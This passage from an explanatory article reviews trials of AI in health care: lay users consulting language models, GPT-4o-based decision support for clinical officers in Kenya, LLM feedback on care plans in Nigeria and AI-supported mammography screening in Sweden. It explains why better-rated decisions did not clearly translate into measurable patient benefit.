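The gap between models and people was much smaller for actions than for conditions, and the action matters more to a patient. Even working alone, the models chose the best action only 56.3% of the time on average. This score counts all wrong actions equally, but participants in every group tended to underestimate urgency, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

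Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a scenario's questions when fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients chose the best action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulated patients' scores on each scenario only weakly predicted people's choice of action and did not predict which conditions people would name.

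The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are at least two years old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but only a new test with people could show whether their users make better decisions. The researchers also paid participants a small fee to imagine being ill. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario describes and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may be too frightened to think clearly.

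### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the officer fills it in, then shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the officer may be about to make a serious mistake. The officer has to acknowledge a red signal but can then carry on as before.

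*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. At each of 15 clinics, Penda had switched the tool on for half of the clinicians, chosen in effect at random. A panel of 108 physicians then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

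Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed this with a trial that measured what happened to patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). The trial was cluster-randomised. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians rather than individual patients, because an officer who had learned from the tool could still apply that knowledge when treating patients without it. Between April and July 2025, 52 officers worked with the tool and 51 without it, and the main analysis covered 9,347 of their patients.

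The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm from errors such as a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of family physicians decided which reported events counted as failures. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which officers had the tool.

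| Measure | Study | Result with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors, judged from records | 2025 | 16% fewer |
| Treatment errors, judged from records | 2025 | 13% fewer |
| Surveyed clinicians who said it improved their care | 2025 | 100% |
| Patients who said they were not feeling better | 2025 | 3.8%, against 4.3% without (not significant) |
| Appropriate diagnosis, judged from records | 2026 | Odds 1.74 times as high (1.28 to 2.36) |
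| Appropriate treatment plan, judged from records | 2026 | Odds 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Patient satisfaction | 2026 | Same median score |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2026 | 2.2%, against 2.0% without (not significant) |

Physicians who read the records saw clear improvements in both studies, and the clinicians liked the tool. Patients' health did not clearly change in either study.

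The failure rates in the last row are slightly higher with the tool, but the trial's planned analysis, which adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, gave an odds ratio of 0.77 in the tool's favour (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, and another contributed 90 and 585. If most of the tool group's patients came from clinics with sicker patients, the group's overall failure rate could be higher even if the tool reduced failures at every clinic. The same thing happened with the treatment in the earlier example, which doctors gave mostly to severely ill patients.

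The adjusted result corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. This rules out a large increase in failures and makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the tool helped. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital, too few to show whether the tool made a difference.

Agweyu and colleagues give several reasons why better care might not have led to measurably better health. They had designed the trial to detect a larger effect, patients' recovery depends on many things besides the consultation, and Penda's standards were already high. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston adds that many primary care patients have conditions that go away without much treatment.

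Clinicians also often did not follow the advice fully. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%, and the panel thought their response was justified in only 28.4%. The trial added no encouragement to use the tool, whereas in the 2025 study Penda coached clinicians and told them how they compared with colleagues at resolving red alerts. The tool's effect in that study grew after this began.

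The earlier study may also have made the trial's two groups more alike. It ended four days before the trial began, and some officers in the control group had presumably used the tool during that study. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians learned to avoid triggering red alerts, so these officers may have kept some of the tool's benefit.

### How many patients a trial needs

The trial's size was based on a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. To see what it could have missed, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the failure rates without and with the tool. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

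$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, the variances in the square brackets add up to 0.0373 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so the trial needs about 73,000 patients per group.

This formula treats patients as independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the number by a design effect of 1.5.

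| Fall in treatment failures | Patients per group | After allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

The numbers rise so quickly because the difference is squared. Agweyu and colleagues aimed for 9,000 patients in total, enough for the first row after allowing for loss to follow-up.

Running the trial for longer with the same clinicians would not have solved the problem. If $m$ is the number of patients per clinician and $\rho$ measures how alike those patients' results are, the design effect is $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 90 patients per clinician, a design effect of 1.5 implies a $\rho$ of about 0.0056. As $m$ grows, the design effect grows almost as fast, so 50 clinicians can never provide as much information as $50/\rho$, or about 8,900, independent patients. Detecting the smallest fall in the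 table would take about 1,200 clinicians in each group with 90 patients each, and Penda employs far fewer clinicians than that.

Such a small fall could still be worthwhile. It would prevent one failure for every 500 patients, and AI Consult's model fees were about $0.04 per patient, or $20 per failure prevented. (The full cost would be higher, because somebody has to build the tool and train people to use it.)

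### Better decisions without visibly better health

The 2025 results suggest how much anyone should have expected patients' health to improve. Korom and colleagues report one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or 72 per 1,000. Since this was a 13% reduction, the reviewers must have found treatment errors in about 550 of every 1,000 visits without the tool. But in the trial, only about 20 of every 1,000 patients seen without the tool had a treatment failure.

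Even if treatment errors caused all 20 failures, only about one error in 28 led to a failure. Preventing 72 typical errors would then prevent about 2.6 failures, lowering the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The trial had only about an 11% chance of detecting a fall that small. This calculation is rough because the two studies defined mistakes differently and the tool may prevent errors that are worse than average. But it shows that the trial could easily have found no significant effect on patients even if the clinicians' decisions had improved as much as the reviewers thought.

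The reviewers' ratings don't prove that patients benefited either. Reviewers judge the record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more in it. A clinician who always asked about allergies but never recorded the answer would appear to make fewer errors once reminded to record it, although the patient received the same care. In the 2025 study, errors fell most in taking a history and examining the patient, by 32%. In the trial, officers could also copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers may sometimes have been rating text that GPT-4o wrote.

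The trial also measured some specific decisions, which are harder to improve through better writing alone. Among patients with a fever, 42% of the tool group received the correct antibiotic treatment, which sometimes meant none, compared with 46% of the control group. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible patients, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the antibiotic comparison involved only 315 patients, so a real improvement could have gone undetected. But neither result shows the improvement that the reviewers saw in diagnoses and treatment plans generally.

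Clinicians' approval is weaker evidence still, since people also tend to like advice that flatters them.

### Three checks on the same care plans in Nigeria

A physician who has examined a patient can notice things that are missing from the record. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had physicians rate care plans for patients they had examined, in a study of 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker first saw each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the patient without using either plan. Afterwards, the physician rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

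Nobody acted on the health workers' plans, so the study measured the quality of decisions and not their effect on health. This also let the study compare two plans for the same patient, which removes the differences between patients that make other trials need so many participants.

The health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the comments. They said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases and reported a model error in 0.5%.

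Three academic doctors also reviewed the notes of 59 patients. The researchers had chosen patients for whom the on-site physician had found the original plan very harmful or had seen a large difference between the plans. The table shows the change in ratings, in percentage points, from the original plans to the revised ones.

| Judgement of the plan | Academic reviewers, 59 patients | On-site physicians, same 59 | On-site physicians, 450 patients |
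|---|---|---|---|
| Contains any error | −15.8 | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| Could cause short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 | −1.8 |
| Could cause long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 | −0.9 |
| Is the less harmful of the two | +25.4 | −7.1 | +2.8 |

All of the academic reviewers' changes were statistically significant, but none of the on-site physicians' were. With only 59 patients, the two groups' estimates for short-term and long-term harm are close enough that chance could explain the gap. The groups differ more clearly in the last row, where the reviewers preferred the revised plans much more often than the original ones, while the physicians who had met the patients showed no clear preference.

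Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's comments led health workers to do more about it, and the academic reviewers expected a larger health benefit from this than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers had more training and may have been better judges of long-term risk. But the physicians had spoken to the patients, and may have doubted that the patients would keep up the treatment or thought that it had little to do with why they came.

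The researchers also used laboratory tests, which didn't depend on either group's opinion. They offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. With the model's comments, the share of patients for whom health workers planned an unnecessary malaria test fell from 52% to 48%, but the share rose from 7% to 11% for urinary infections and from 8% to 13% for anaemia. The comments did not significantly increase the number of cases found or improve the match between treatments and test results.

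Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the model was poor at identifying who needed an anaemia test, because only one of the 27 added tests (3.7%) was positive, compared with 10.9% of everyone they assessed for anaemia. But if the health workers had picked 27 of those patients at random, they would have found one case or none about 19% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. The on-site physicians' plans also missed nearly all the anaemia cases, which is a reason not to treat their judgement as the correct answer.

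The health workers in the study also did little to filter the model's advice. The model recommended 3.8 changes per patient. About half would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and about a third would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the changes that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. A hospital that relies on its staff to catch a system's bad advice should test whether they do.

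These health workers were treating patients beyond their usual role and said they would normally have referred 77% of them to a physician. The Nigerian results show that people who only read the notes can see a benefit that the physicians who treated the patients don't. They don't show that Penda's reviewers were wrong, because Penda's clinical officers have more clinical training than the Nigerian health workers and use a different tool.

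### AI-supported breast cancer screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening measured a patient outcome in a group large enough to give a fairly precise estimate. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to AI-supported screening.

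In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested the whole procedure, including the radiologists' decisions, not just the software's accuracy.

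The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening and diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group (about 93 cases). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. This design makes sense when the new procedure has another advantage, in this case less reading for radiologists. The margin was 20%, so the whole confidence interval for the ratio had to lie below 1.20. Its upper end was 1.18, so the AI procedure passed. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because that would have required the whole confidence interval to lie below 1.

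The trial's best single estimate is 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 41% of the time. By the formula used for the Kenyan trial, confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 would take about 590,000 women in each group. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes the result as non-inferior, which is more accurate than AusDoc's headline that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%.

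The 20% margin also reflects a judgement about how many extra interval cancers are acceptable in return for saving radiologists' time. At the control group's rate, it allows up to about 35 more per 100,000 women. The same data would not have shown non-inferiority with a 15% margin. Women who go for screening may disagree with radiologists or health services about the right margin.

The trial found a clearer difference in sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra cancers found did not come with a higher rate of false alarms.

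Sensitivity was higher in the AI group mostly because screening found more cancers, not because it missed fewer. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

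Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early could save lives if they would later have become dangerous. Others might never have caused harm, and the women who had them would then have been treated unnecessarily. Both kinds count as successes in the sensitivity figure.

The AI group's interval cancers also included fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large tumours (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, so they are not firm evidence of a reduction. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, the trial's senior author, Kristina Lång, calls the interval cancer rate a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. Researchers measure a surrogate outcome when measuring the one they care about would take too long or require too many people. Even if she is right, the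 trial doesn't show that deaths will fall, because the interval cancer rate may not have changed.

A screening service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the procedure on this evidence, because it needs to know that care won't become much worse. A company would need to follow far more women for much longer to claim that its system prevents deaths.
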